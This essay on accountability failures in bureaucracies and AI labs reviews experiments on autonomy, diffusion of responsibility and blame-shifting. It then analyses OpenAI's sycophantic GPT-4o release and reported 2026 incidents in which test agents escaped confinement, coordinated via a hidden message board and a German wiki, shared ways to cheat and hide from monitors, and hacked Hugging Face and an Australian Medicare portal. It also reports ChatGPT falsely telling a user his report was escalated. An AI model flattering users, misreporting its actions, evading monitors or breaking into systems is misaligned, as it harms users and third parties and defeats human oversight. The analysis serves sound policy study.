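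Larger but weaker evidence comes from Nigeria. Rasul and Rogger (2018), in *Management of Bureaucrats and Public Service Delivery*, compared engineers' independent assessments of 4,700 public projects with a survey of how the responsible organisations managed their staff. Most of the projects were construction work such as roads and buildings, according to *Managing bureaucrats* by the IGC, a research centre that funded the work. Organisations that gave officials more autonomy completed more of the work, and those that relied more on incentives and monitoring completed less. An earlier version of the paper, covering 63 organisations, put the difference in completion at 18 per cent for each standard deviation of autonomy. An IGC policy summary (2014) adds that autonomy helped especially where more officials reported seeing corruption. We would expect the opposite if officials mainly used their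 autonomy to steal.

These are correlations, however, because nobody assigned the management practices at random. Ministries may tighten monitoring because their projects are already failing, or leave officials alone because those officials are good at their jobs. Rasul, Rogger and Williams, in *Management and Bureaucratic Effectiveness*, found the same pattern in 3,600 projects in Ghana, but that is also a correlation. The Pakistani experiment makes it more believable that autonomy itself helped, though it involved buying stationery, which is very different from building a road.

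Tighter control worked on Gujarat's auditors, who had the strongest reason to lie, while looser control worked in Punjab, where the approvers were the main obstacle. These results don't support trusting officials in general. Giving officials more discretion seems to help when they use it better than the people who previously held that power, but this is hard to know in advance. Robodebt took discretion away from the compliance officers who had been protecting recipients and gave more influence to a branch under pressure to find debts.

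### When one refusal changes nothing

Laboratory experiments are less realistic than these trials, but they can isolate reasons people go along with something they dislike. One reason is the belief that refusing would make no difference. As chief financial officer of the energy company Enron, Andrew Fastow helped hide its losses. He later said that if he had refused, "they would have just found another CFO", but that this did not excuse him.

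Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019), in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, tested this kind of reasoning on 252 people, mostly students, in Bonn. Of these, 124 decided alone whether to receive €10 and have a healthy young mouse gassed, or receive nothing and let it live about two more years. They watched a video of the killing first. The other 128 decided in groups of eight, each responsible for eight mice. Anyone who agreed to the killing got €10, and if one person agreed, all eight mice died. The mice were surplus animals that a laboratory would otherwise have killed, so the experiment saved some of them, but the participants learned this only afterwards.

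Among those deciding alone, 46.0 per cent chose the money. In the groups, 58.6 per cent did, although more mice were at stake. The researchers explain the increase with a simple model. Let the value of €10 to a person be 1, let *c* be how bad the mice's deaths are for that person on the same scale, and let *p* be the chance that everyone else in the group refuses. Taking the money gives 1 − *c*. Refusing gives −(1 − *p*)*c* on average, because the mice may die anyway. Taking the money is therefore better when

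1 − *c* > −(1 − *p*)*c*, or *c* < 1/*p*

A person deciding alone is certain to affect the outcome (*p* = 1), so they take the money only if the death matters less to them than €10. If *p* is one in ten, the same person takes the money unless the deaths matter to them at least as much as €100. As the model predicts, people who thought their own choice was unlikely to matter were much more willing to kill. About 18 per cent of those who were certain their choice would not matter still refused.

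Every mouse in all 16 groups died, but the researchers' rule would almost certainly have produced this result without any change in people's behaviour. If 46 per cent of people will take the money, the chance that all eight members of a group refuse is 0.54⁸, or about 0.7 per cent. The psychological effect was real but moderate, and the decision rule caused most of the deaths. If any one of the same people could have vetoed the killing, the mice would nearly always have lived, as long as the veto didn't make anyone more careless.

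The team repeated the experiment with €15 donations to a charity for children with cancer. Of the people deciding alone, 39.7 per cent kept €10 for themselves, compared with 58.3 per cent in groups, where one selfish choice cancelled all eight donations. In a second round that participants had not expected, the share rose by 12.5 percentage points in the groups and by less than one point among those deciding alone. People in groups had greatly overestimated their own influence at first, and experience made them more realistic and more selfish. Observers with no stake in the outcome made similar estimates, which suggests that participants had not invented their beliefs to excuse themselves.

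In another version, eight people decided one after another and could see what those before them had done. Once somebody had destroyed the donation, about 95 per cent of those who came later took the money too. Among those who went first, the share who took the money rose from 43.3 per cent in the first round to 76.7 per cent in the second.

The experiment only partly resembles a file passing through a series of offices. In the laboratory, nobody could restore the donation once somebody had destroyed it, so the later participants were right that refusing was useless. Several of the Robodebt officials who assumed that someone else had checked the law, however, could have raised the matter with a minister.

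### Handing the decision to someone else

Another reason to go along with a bad decision is that the blame will fall on somebody else. In *Shifting the Blame*, Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) studied this with students in Zurich, who played in groups of four, here called a leader, a deputy and two recipients. The leader could divide 20 points, each worth three Swiss francs, either equally, with 5 for everyone, or unfairly, with 9 each for the leader and the deputy and 1 each for the recipients. The leader could instead leave the choice to the deputy, who could not decline. In some versions, one of the recipients could then give up one point to deduct as many as seven from the others.

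When a deputy chose the unfair split, recipients punished mainly the deputy and hardly punished the leader, although the leader had chosen to delegate and gained just as much. Leaders seem to have expected this, since they delegated three times as often when recipients could punish as when punishment was impossible. About 40 per cent of deputies chose the unfair split, which gave the leader 9 points instead of 5. Before any punishment, delegating therefore earned a leader 0.4 × 9 + 0.6 × 5 = 6.6 points on average, compared with 5 for choosing the fair split.

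The recipients blamed leaders only slightly more when the motive for delegating was more obvious. In this variant, the leader could only choose the fair split or delegate, so delegating was the only way to get an unfair result. In another variant, the same people played ten rounds. The leaders learned to delegate more often over time, but the recipients did not start punishing them more. Leaders who delegated to a die also escaped some of the blame, but less than those who delegated to a person.

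Bartling and Fischbacher cite a consultancy that openly advertised this service, offering interim executives who would make unpopular decisions and then leave, so that the permanent managers could start "untainted". However, delegation does not always shift blame. In *Shifting blame*, Garofalo and Rott let decision-makers use a spokesperson to announce a choice they had made themselves. When there was room for shifting blame, recipients punished both the decision-maker and the spokesperson more often and more heavily if the spokesperson announced an unfair decision than if the decision-maker did. Garofalo and Rott attribute the extra punishment to the way the spokespeople delivered the news.

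An accountability sink is worse than a decision delegated to a deputy. In the versions of the Zurich game that allowed punishment, recipients could at least punish whoever had made the choice. People who received a false Robodebt demand usually did not know which official had designed the calculation or how to reach anyone who could change it.

### What carries over to AI labs

The case for independent auditors probably carries over best to AI. An AI lab that can choose and pay its evaluator has the same reason as a textile factory in Gujarat to prefer a lenient one, and the evaluator has the same reason to please the lab. Duflo and colleagues believe every market for third-party audits has this problem. They acknowledge that auditors have more reputation to lose in a market with only a few large firms, but point out that this has not kept American auditing reliable.

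The details would have to differ. Duflo and colleagues suggest that auditors of complex businesses might need assignments longer than a year, because they need time to understand the business. Honest reports changed what Gujarat's dirtiest factories did because the regulator could penalise them by cutting off their electricity. An honest report on an AI model may change little if nobody who reads it can delay the release.

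It is harder to say how highly paid staff would respond. The best auditors in Gujarat earned about $350 more per audit than the worst, and the participants in Bonn gave up €10. Someone at an AI lab may hold shares worth far more than any bonus for accuracy, which gives them a stronger reason to stay quiet. But engineers whom competitors want to hire can afford to resign, unlike many officials with a pension to protect.

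Rare disasters are the most serious difficulty for these experiments. Suppose a company has a one in 1,000 chance of a catastrophe each year, and a new rule halves that chance. By the usual statistical standards, an experiment would need about 47,000 company-years in each group to have a good chance of detecting the improvement, and there are only a handful of frontier AI labs. The trials in India and Pakistan avoided this problem because pollution and prices vary every day and researchers can measure them cheaply.

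AI evaluation also has no equivalent of an engineer who returns to the chimney ten days later. A second team can repeat a lab's evaluation to check whether the first team reported it honestly, but if the test is badly designed, both teams will get the same misleading answer. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical alternative, in which whoever commissions the check secretly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it. This might suit AI well. A lab could give evaluators some models with a known hidden fault, and assign at random whether the lab or an outside body chose and paid the evaluators. Since a lab runs many evaluations a year, the experiment could compare individual evaluations instead of whole companies, and researchers would not have to wait for a disaster.

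## OpenAI's release of an overly flattering ChatGPT in April 2025

Honest testers can approve a bad product if none of their tests measures what is wrong with it. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model. Three days later, it began withdrawing the update because ChatGPT was flattering users excessively. The chatbot had about 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

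On 2 May OpenAI published a post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which explains how it trains and reviews updates. Willison (2025), in *2nd May 2025*, compared it to a good report on a computer outage. Like Google's blameless reports, it names nobody, but it is also a company's account of its own mistake. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for the New York Times and reported some of what the post-mortem left out in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*.

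### How ratings can train flattery

Sycophancy in a language model is a tendency to tell users what they want to hear, even when it is false or harmful. When someone mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, citing Bloomberg, reports that ChatGPT also gave affirmations celebrating hunger to a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for them. OpenAI found that the update also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

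OpenAI takes a model already trained on a large body of text and trains it further on examples of ideal answers. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, several "reward signals" score them, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals cover, among other things, whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The weight given to each signal strongly affects how the model ends up behaving.

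Suppose, as an invented example, that a user asks about a weak business plan. An honest answer scores 8 out of 10 on the older signals and 5 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 5 and 9. If approval has weight *w* and the older signals have weight 1 − *w*, the totals are

honest answer: 8(1 − *w*) + 5*w* = 8 − 3*w*

flattering answer: 5(1 − *w*) + 9*w* = 5 + 4*w*

The flattering answer scores higher once *w* is above 3/7, or about 43 per cent. At 40 per cent, training still narrowly favours honesty, and at 45 per cent it favours flattery. A modest change in *w* can therefore reverse what the model learns.

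The April update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes to memory and fresher data. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. This seems similar to Holmström and Milgrom's model, in which a bonus for speed draws effort away from care. Each change had looked beneficial when engineers tested it separately, but separate tests can miss the combined effect of several changes. The rules for changed aircraft had the same weakness in the case of the 737 MAX.

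A thumbs-up also rates a single answer, and flattery may be pleasant once but harmful over a month. OpenAI conceded in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), its first statement on the problem, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

### What the review measured

Engineers had made many versions of the April update, each with a slightly different training recipe. They picked a handful and ran A/B tests, which compared how the versions did with a small share of users. Staff called the winning version HH. The table draws on the post-mortem and on what employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

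| Stage | What it measured | What it reported about HH | Influence on the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness, on prepared sets of questions | Generally good results | Stood in for usefulness to real users |
| Expert testing, or "vibe checks" | How the model came across in conversation to experienced model designers | Some testers felt that it was slightly off | Advice only |
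| Safety evaluations | Mainly whether a malicious user could do direct harm, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | Among the highest scores of the candidates | Could block a release |
| A/B tests | Thumbs up and down, preferences between two answers, and patterns of use | Users preferred its answers and were more likely to return daily | Decided the matter |

No stage of the release process measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, already discouraged it. Researchers at the company were studying related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the chatbot, but their work was not yet part of that process. Even the tests for hallucination (making things up) and deception served mostly to track progress, and a bad result did not normally stop a launch.

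A sycophancy test can be simple. A tester can ask each question twice, adding the second time that the user believes a wrong answer, and count how often the model changes its answer. Anthropic had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022, so even without hindsight, OpenAI should have had one.

The A/B tests had two further limits. If they compared HH with the version already in use, as is normal, they could show which one users preferred but not whether both were too flattering. The shuttle's reviews had a similar flaw, because each started from the conclusion of the last. Rare harms also have little effect on an average rating. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be seven people in a trial of 10,000. An update that doubled that number would barely change the average rating, and some of the seven additional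 people might give it a thumbs-up.

### The decision to release

The Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH did too much to keep conversations going and gave too much praise. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had set up a channel on Slack, the company's messaging system, to discuss the model's sycophancy. According to the post-mortem, testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. Both accounts could be literally true if the team discussed the problem on Slack and never recorded it as a test result. But someone who read only the post-mortem would think the testers had been much vaguer than they apparently were.

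OpenAI says it had to decide whether to withhold the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers", despite its good results. It released the update because the users who had tried it liked it.

Releasing the update was defensible under the procedure. It had passed every test that could stop it, and the company expected its effects to be subtle. Testers' impressions are also hard to check, and an experienced tester may simply dislike change. Suppose one update in ten is bad, and testers feel uneasy about 80 per cent of the bad ones and 20 per cent of the good ones. Out of 100 updates, they would object to eight bad ones and 18 good ones, so a manager who always overruled them would be right in 18 of 26 cases.

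But the same invented figures show why managers should not have ignored the testers. When testers object, the chance that an update is bad rises from 10 per cent to about 31. That is too low for an automatic veto but easily high enough to justify a few days' delay, which OpenAI could have used to turn the complaint into a test. At the Challenger teleconference, NASA's managers asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern when there was no time left to do so. OpenAI, as far as it has disclosed, had no launch window to meet.

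The result went against OpenAI's own Model Spec, which discourages flattery whether or not people enjoy it. The A/B tests may still have been accurate. OpenAI's most vocal users complained the loudest, but most people may have preferred HH. If so, measuring user preferences more carefully would only have made the company more confident in its mistake.

### Withdrawal and promises

OpenAI began to release the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, and the rollback took about 24 hours.

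Unlike a shuttle launch, a software release can be undone, which is a respectable argument for releasing sooner and watching closely, but only if the previous version is sound. OpenAI restored a version from late March, which staff called GG, but Altman, the chief executive, wrote publicly that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic. OpenAI kept GG because it did not want to lose that version's gains in maths, science and coding.

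OpenAI's leaders had warnings about ChatGPT's behaviour in March, when Altman and others received puzzling emails from people who said the chatbot understood them as nobody else had. Altman asked colleagues to look into it, but the company's investigators were searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and not yet for users in distress.

The post-mortem's most important promise was to treat behaviour problems, including hallucination, deception and personality, as grounds for blocking a release. OpenAI said it would do this based on testers' impressions or rough measurements, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to add sycophancy evaluations to the release process, improve its other tests, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. For some updates, it planned an extra "alpha" phase in which volunteers would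 try the model and comment on it. Comments might well be more informative than clicks, because a person can explain that an answer was pleasant but useless.

These changes address the right failure, but the promise does not specify how strong testers' impressions must be to stop a launch, or who decides. If the managers who want to release an update also judge the objections to it, they can still conclude that the testers are only worried about style.

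### The role of engagement figures

Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that people were more likely to come back daily to HH. By then, the share of users who returned each day or week had become an important measure for the team in charge of ChatGPT. In its post-mortem, OpenAI lists "usage patterns" among the things that A/B tests record but does not mention that HH did well on them. The decision looks less innocent because OpenAI had a commercial reason to believe the test results.

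The company replies that it aims for "healthy engagement". Its spokeswoman, Hannah Wong, said it pays attention to whether people return because returning shows that ChatGPT is useful to them. That is a fair inference for many products, but researchers at OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had followed 981 people for a month and found that the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. The study does not prove that use caused harm, since lonely people may simply use ChatGPT more, but it makes frequent use a doubtful sign of benefit.

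Lawsuits go further and allege that OpenAI wanted the flattery. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed in June, alleges that the company designed ChatGPT to affirm whatever users told it in order to prolong conversations, collect training data and sell subscriptions. It relies largely on press reports and published studies. It says, for example, that ChatGPT tells people "yes" about ten times as often as "no", but this proves little without knowing how often "yes" was the right answer. Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) likewise alleges that OpenAI built GPT-4o "to maximize engagement". Eight more states sued in October, and *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that they also treat sycophancy as evidence that the company was trying to make users dependent.

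The case of Allan Brooks, a Canadian recruiter, is more informative because it began after the rollback. In May 2025, ChatGPT persuaded him over several weeks that he had made a revolutionary mathematical discovery. He asked it for a reality check more than 50 times, and it reassured him each time, according to Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint* (2025). Google's chatbot, Gemini, then told him that the discovery had almost no chance of being real. When he tried to report the problem through ChatGPT, it falsely told him that it was escalating the conversation to OpenAI for review. This is a new form of accountability sink, in which the product accepts a report that nobody receives. The legal complaint is one side's account, but it quotes the conversations at length, and they suggest that withdrawing HH did not end the problem.

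The reporting supports a weaker charge than the lawsuits make. Engineers produced many versions, users came back most to one that flattered them, and managers took this as a sign of quality. This could have happened without anyone at OpenAI intending flattery. OpenAI withdrew the version within days even though it brought people back more often, which suggests that the company did not want flattery above all else, although public ridicule gave it little choice.

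A subpoena from New York's attorney general in June 2026 covered both user engagement and sycophancy, according to Ynetnews' *IPO-bound OpenAI hit with new probe over ChatGPT safety practices*. OpenAI promised to respond "constructively", Fortune (2026) reported. It responded to the October lawsuits by saying that no system can be perfect and that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections", according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). In that response, OpenAI defended its safeguards for teenagers but did not address the allegation about engagement.

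### Whether the new checks worked

ChatGPT later became less sycophantic. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default model in August 2025, validated users less and pushed back against delusions. That October, Stanford psychiatrists and Common Sense Media, a group that reviews technology for children, found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. OpenAI said it had made its safeguards more reliable in long conversations.

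It is harder to tell from outside whether the release review improved. A better model may result from better training, and the public usually doesn't learn about updates that reviewers block. Commercial pressure on reviewers continued. Some users found GPT-5 cold, and in October 2025 Altman announced that the company had dealt with the serious mental health issues and could therefore make ChatGPT friendlier again. That month Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of 5 per cent more daily users by the end of the year.

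In August 2026 OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens, with stronger safeguards and parental controls. That October, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported that Common Sense Media had tested it and called it an unacceptable risk after it failed in five key areas. The verdict concerns teenagers' safety in general, so it is only indirect evidence about sycophancy, but it came more than a year after OpenAI had promised to let behaviour problems stop a launch.

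## How warnings and notices travelled in OpenAI's agent incidents of 2026

The testers who disliked the flattering ChatGPT of 2025 had little evidence beyond their unease. In 2026 some of OpenAI's staff had much better evidence of a problem, but it did not reach the people who decided whether testing could go on. That spring and summer, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) left OpenAI's test environments and entered other organisations' systems. These organisations included Hugging Face, a public platform for sharing AI models and datasets, and Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, the country's public health insurance.

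The fullest account of the Hugging Face breach is OpenAI's own, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August with a longer technical report. Outsiders have checked only part of it. OpenAI invited three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, which study AI risks, but it set the terms of their review, according to Nolan (2026) in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*. The researchers had a few days at OpenAI's offices and looked at roughly the week of the breach, so their review did not cover the warnings of May and June.

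### From late May to 20 July

In late May a team at OpenAI saw an agent using an improvised message board to communicate with other agents, although each was supposed to work alone. The team also saw agents reaching the internet from tests that did not allow it. OpenAI's post does not identify the team or explain what the team did with this information.

The next warning came on Saturday 27 June, when a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity. Responders traced it to agents that were using the message board to move through the network. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that the on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop. They may have thought the activity was normal, since OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. But moving through the company's own network was not part of attacking the targets the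 agents had been given.

A week later the agents' activity overloaded an internal system and brought it down. On 5 July OpenAI opened a security incident. The security team closed the weakness it knew about, removed exposed passwords and keys, and rebuilt the system, which happened to erase the agents' messages. OpenAI writes that the existence of the message board was "not apparent" to the leaders responsible for this work. On-call responders had traced an alert to the board eight days before.

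The leaders treated the matter as an outage caused by a security flaw. They fixed both, and tests resumed. This was a sensible response to the problem they thought they had. If they had known that agents had been getting out and communicating since May, they would have had reason to ask whether the agents would find another way. The agents had found one by 8 July.

Over the next few days, agents broke into Hugging Face and obtained some private data. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. The next day OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July. Its investigators connected the agents to the breach on 20 July, and the company told the public the next day. iTnews'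 *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites people familiar with the investigation who said OpenAI noticed only well after the threat was contained and somebody had alerted the FBI.

The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* concludes that OpenAI "knew in late May" that its models were reaching the open internet. One team knew, but the people who restarted the tests in July apparently did not, which is another example of Vaughan's structural secrecy. OpenAI seems unsure how harshly to judge this. It wrote in its technical report that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in its post the same day that they "should have".

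The stronger wording is more accurate, because OpenAI had switched off internet access for these tests and a team saw agents using the internet anyway. That observation was enough to show that the confinement had failed, even without knowing about Hugging Face.

### What several weak warnings add up to

Even careful people can miss a danger when each has only part of the evidence. In an invented example, a serious fault in a company's testing environment has a prior probability of 1 per cent. Three teams each notice a different sign of trouble, and each sign is six times as likely if the fault is real as if it is not. Nothing links the signs apart from the fault.

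The odds of a fault start at 1 to 99. One sign multiplies them by six, making them 6 to 99, which is a chance of 6/105, or about 6 per cent. All three signs together multiply the starting odds by 6 × 6 × 6 = 216, making them 216 to 99, which is a chance of 216/315, or about 69 per cent.

Suppose also that stopping a test does 1 unit of harm, and that a fault does 10 units if nobody stops the test. Stopping is then worthwhile when the chance of a fault is above 10 per cent. Each team sees only a 6 per cent chance, so it is right to do nothing, even though anyone who saw all three signs would stop the test.

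The same example can be used to compare different stopping rules over many tests. Suppose each team notices its sign in 60 per cent of tests with a fault and 10 per cent of tests without one. In a thousand tests, ten would have a fault, and the average results would be as follows.

| Rule | Faults caught (of 10) | Needless stops (of 990) | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never stop | 0 | 0 | 100 |
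| Stop if any team notices a sign | 9.4 | 268 | 284 |
| Stop if at least two teams do | 6.5 | 28 | 69 |
| Stop only if all three do | 2.2 | 1 | 82 |

Telling every team to stop the test whenever it is worried would be worse than never stopping. The best rule is to wait for two signs before stopping, but it works only if teams report signs they consider too weak to act on and somebody collects the reports. A busy team has little reason to send such a report unless it is required to.

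This example is rather generous to OpenAI, because the evidence was much stronger than the example assumes. A team that watches agents break out of a test has seen the fault itself, and should not need two other teams to confirm it. On the other side, though less importantly, the observation in May and the alert in June both involved the message board, so they were not independent and add less than two separate signs would.

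### The notice to Services Australia

The Hugging Face warnings got lost inside one company. A notice about the Medicare breach had to pass from OpenAI to a government, and both were slow to handle it. In November, a minister tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in the Australian parliament, which show how the notice travelled. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) goes through them day by day.

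Early on 19 June, Australian time, an agent that OpenAI had asked to research medical spending entered the portal for Medicare statistics and retrieved public and non-public data. It was still 18 June in the United States, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) notes that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, gave that date. OpenAI found the incident when it reviewed billions of its training and testing records, and its security team had documented it by 12 August.

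At 2.42 am Canberra time on 10 September, OpenAI emailed an address that Services Australia provides for the public to report security flaws. The email described a "security vulnerability" that an OpenAI model had found and used. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model had reached patients' records or personal information, and offered to brief the agency's security staff.

Staff at Services Australia did not find the email until the afternoon of Friday 11 September, during a daily check of the inbox. On Monday the security team began to test whether the flaw was real, and its head gave other technology executives "an initial heads-up" about a potential vulnerability. The team confirmed the flaw on Tuesday. The prime minister's office, the country's cyber security coordinator and its AI Safety Institute heard about the incident nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

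| Period | Length | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | 54 days at most | OpenAI had not found the incident |
| 12 August to 10 September | 29 days at least | OpenAI knew but had not told Services Australia |
| 10 to 19 September | 9 days | The notice moved from the inbox to the prime minister's office |

The agency's staff followed a sensible procedure for an inbox where strangers report flaws. Some reports are presumably mistaken, so it makes sense to check whether a flaw exists before alarming anyone important. But the procedure led staff to treat the email as a question about software, when its most important news was that a foreign company's AI agent had already broken into a government system. That was true whether or not the technicians could reproduce the flaw, and ministers needed to hear it straight away.

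OpenAI's decision to write to a public inbox is harder to defend. That is a reasonable way to report a flaw one has merely noticed, but OpenAI was reporting something its own agent had done, and it had known for at least four weeks. It could surely have found a senior official to call. KLM's managers, who apparently never called the squirrel shelter, made a similar mistake.

By 24 September Albanese had made the breach public. He complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to reveal it (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*) and called the breach "obviously unacceptable" (Gulf News, 2026, *Australia PM calls OpenAI health website breach ‘obviously unacceptable’*). ABC News' *'Extreme concern': OpenAI agent hacked Australian public health website* (2026) covers the same briefing. His complaint was fair, since his own government accounted for only about a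 tenth of the delay. The tabled messages also show that government staff worried OpenAI might announce the breach before they were ready to. The government has since set up a taskforce and a rapid review, and plans an AI safety law in 2027.

### The German wiki

OpenAI eventually reported the Medicare breach to the government concerned, but in another case it said nothing until outsiders found out. Four researchers discovered that agents had taken over public wikis, websites that anyone can edit, and were using them to exchange messages about a test. *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) described their findings on 4 September, a few hours after the story broke.

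The main site was DseWiki, a nearly abandoned German wiki about programming. According to Nolan, agents used it for about two months and made more than 15,000 edits, sharing tips on how to cheat and hide it from the people monitoring them. The wiki's moderators began deleting the pages in June. The agents' activity stopped abruptly after visitors with links to OpenAI looked at the site, so the researchers inferred that OpenAI's staff had found out and shut the agents down.

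Reuters broke the news, citing unnamed OpenAI employees who said they had known about the wiki for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI confirmed the incident only after this report. It denied that any of its lawyers had pressured employees, but the employees had said the pressure came from executives. It did not disclose when it had learned of the incident. It argued that the wiki was another example of a kind of misbehaviour it had already disclosed, and that the industry had no standard for reporting such incidents.

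Bureaucracy explains this case less well than the Hugging Face one. If the employees are right, the information reached senior people, who decided not to publish it. Nobody has tested the employees' claim in public, but other evidence also suggests that OpenAI was reluctant to disclose such information. After the Hugging Face breach, two Democratic members of Congress, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, asked OpenAI whether it knew of any similar cases. Ryan said the company had refused to answer.

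Still, OpenAI was right that no standard existed. Without one, a manager who prefers to say nothing can sincerely believe the incident is too minor to report, and nobody can point to a rule he has broken.

### Why reporting was optional

California, New York and Illinois require companies that develop frontier models to report "critical safety incidents", which all three states define in the same way. Arnold and Llerena (2026) examined this definition in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, soon after the Hugging Face breach. It covers four kinds of incident, three of which require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage. Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, so only the remaining kind could apply.

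It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and must show a "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena thought that the agents might have deceived OpenAI, or might simply have used every available means to solve their task. The test was meant to measure hacking skill, not to provoke a real attack on a company, so the incident arguably happened outside such a test. The risk condition was the hardest to meet, because a break-in that does little damage is far from catastrophic. They concluded that the laws arguably did not cover the breach.

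They were writing in July, and what came out later makes their conclusion less secure. The agents on the wiki had discussed how to hide from human monitors, which looks much more like deception. OpenAI has also called the Hugging Face breach a "warning shot" and evidence that today's models could cause loss-of-control incidents. A regulator could quote this to argue that the breach showed an increased risk of catastrophe, though whether it crossed the risk thresholds in OpenAI's own safety framework is a separate question. But OpenAI reached this view after five weeks of investigation, and a duty to report has to apply before anyone has investigated. Arnold and Llerena make the same objection, arguing that the law should not require information about an incident's severity as a condition of reporting, because reports are supposed to produce that information.

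Even when an incident must be reported, the report needs little more than the incident's date and a short summary. Nolan states that no American law required OpenAI to disclose incidents of this kind.

European law is stricter. Under Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, providers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office within 15 days, and the most serious ones within two. On 7 September the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had sent it a report about the German wiki, but would not say when. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, asked whether OpenAI had answered the Commission while stonewalling Congress, and whether this showed that voluntary reporting was not enough.

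If a 15-day reporting limit had applied to the Medicare breach, counted from 12 August, it would have run out on 27 August, two weeks before OpenAI's email. But the report would have gone to the AI Office in Brussels, which might not have helped Australia. Someone whose system has been broken into needs to be told directly, and sooner than a regulator studying trends.

Arnold and Llerena want the duty to report an incident to depend on what others could learn from it. A company would have to report unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced ability in dangerous fields such as biology and hacking, and failures of its own safeguards, even if nobody had come to harm. The duty would cover models used only inside the company, since these are often the most capable and have the fewest restrictions. The company could send a short notice first and the details later, so that its staff could concentrate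 on stopping the damage. Regulators could demand more information and would pass what they learned to whoever could act on it.

They also point out that if a company has to report only what its risk assessments uncover, and the law sets no minimum standard for those assessments, the company is better off assessing less. Minimum requirements would remove that incentive, and so would letting companies combine and anonymise some of their reports.

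These proposals would have caught both the Hugging Face breach and the wiki. But a broad duty to report would also bring in many reports of small oddities, and someone has to read them. Services Australia took a day and a half to open one important email, and the FDA fell far behind with its reviews of coronavirus tests. Arnold and Llerena accept that governments would need more staff and probably outside auditors. Without that extra capacity, the duty would produce symbolic compliance, in which reports meet the requirement but nobody reads them.

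Other labs have had this problem too. Axios reports that in the weeks after the breach, Anthropic and Meta both said their models had hacked real systems during tests.

### Haste and too little procedure

Four people familiar with how OpenAI trains models gave Reuters an explanation that has little to do with bureaucracy. They said OpenAI often ran several evaluations at once, and these worked so fast and produced so much data that employees sometimes struggled to keep up. The Iowa Attorney General (2026) and the attorneys general of fourteen other states quoted this in a letter to Altman on 3 August. They also cited reports that monitoring systems had been disconnected in earlier tests, and that an agent had left notes on how others could free themselves from OpenAI's constraints.

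Fried and Sabin (2026) report in *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents* that many security experts similarly thought basic security controls could have prevented many of the incidents, and did not see the incidents as the start of AI agents taking over the internet. Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that both sides had a point. Chen said models had improved faster than the company expected, but "there are also things internally that we can change and improve".

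OpenAI's own findings support the charge that it had too little procedure. It had strong protections for the models it sold. Software reviewed their actions, and other software checked their "chain of thought", the notes a model writes while solving a problem, for signs of misconduct. OpenAI also used this monitoring on many of its large training runs and most of its internal coding work. But it did not apply either protection to the tests that led to the Hugging Face breach, which used models with reduced safeguards. OpenAI reduced the safeguards because a test of the worst a model can do is useless if the model refuses to try, but this does not explain why it left the tests unmonitored.

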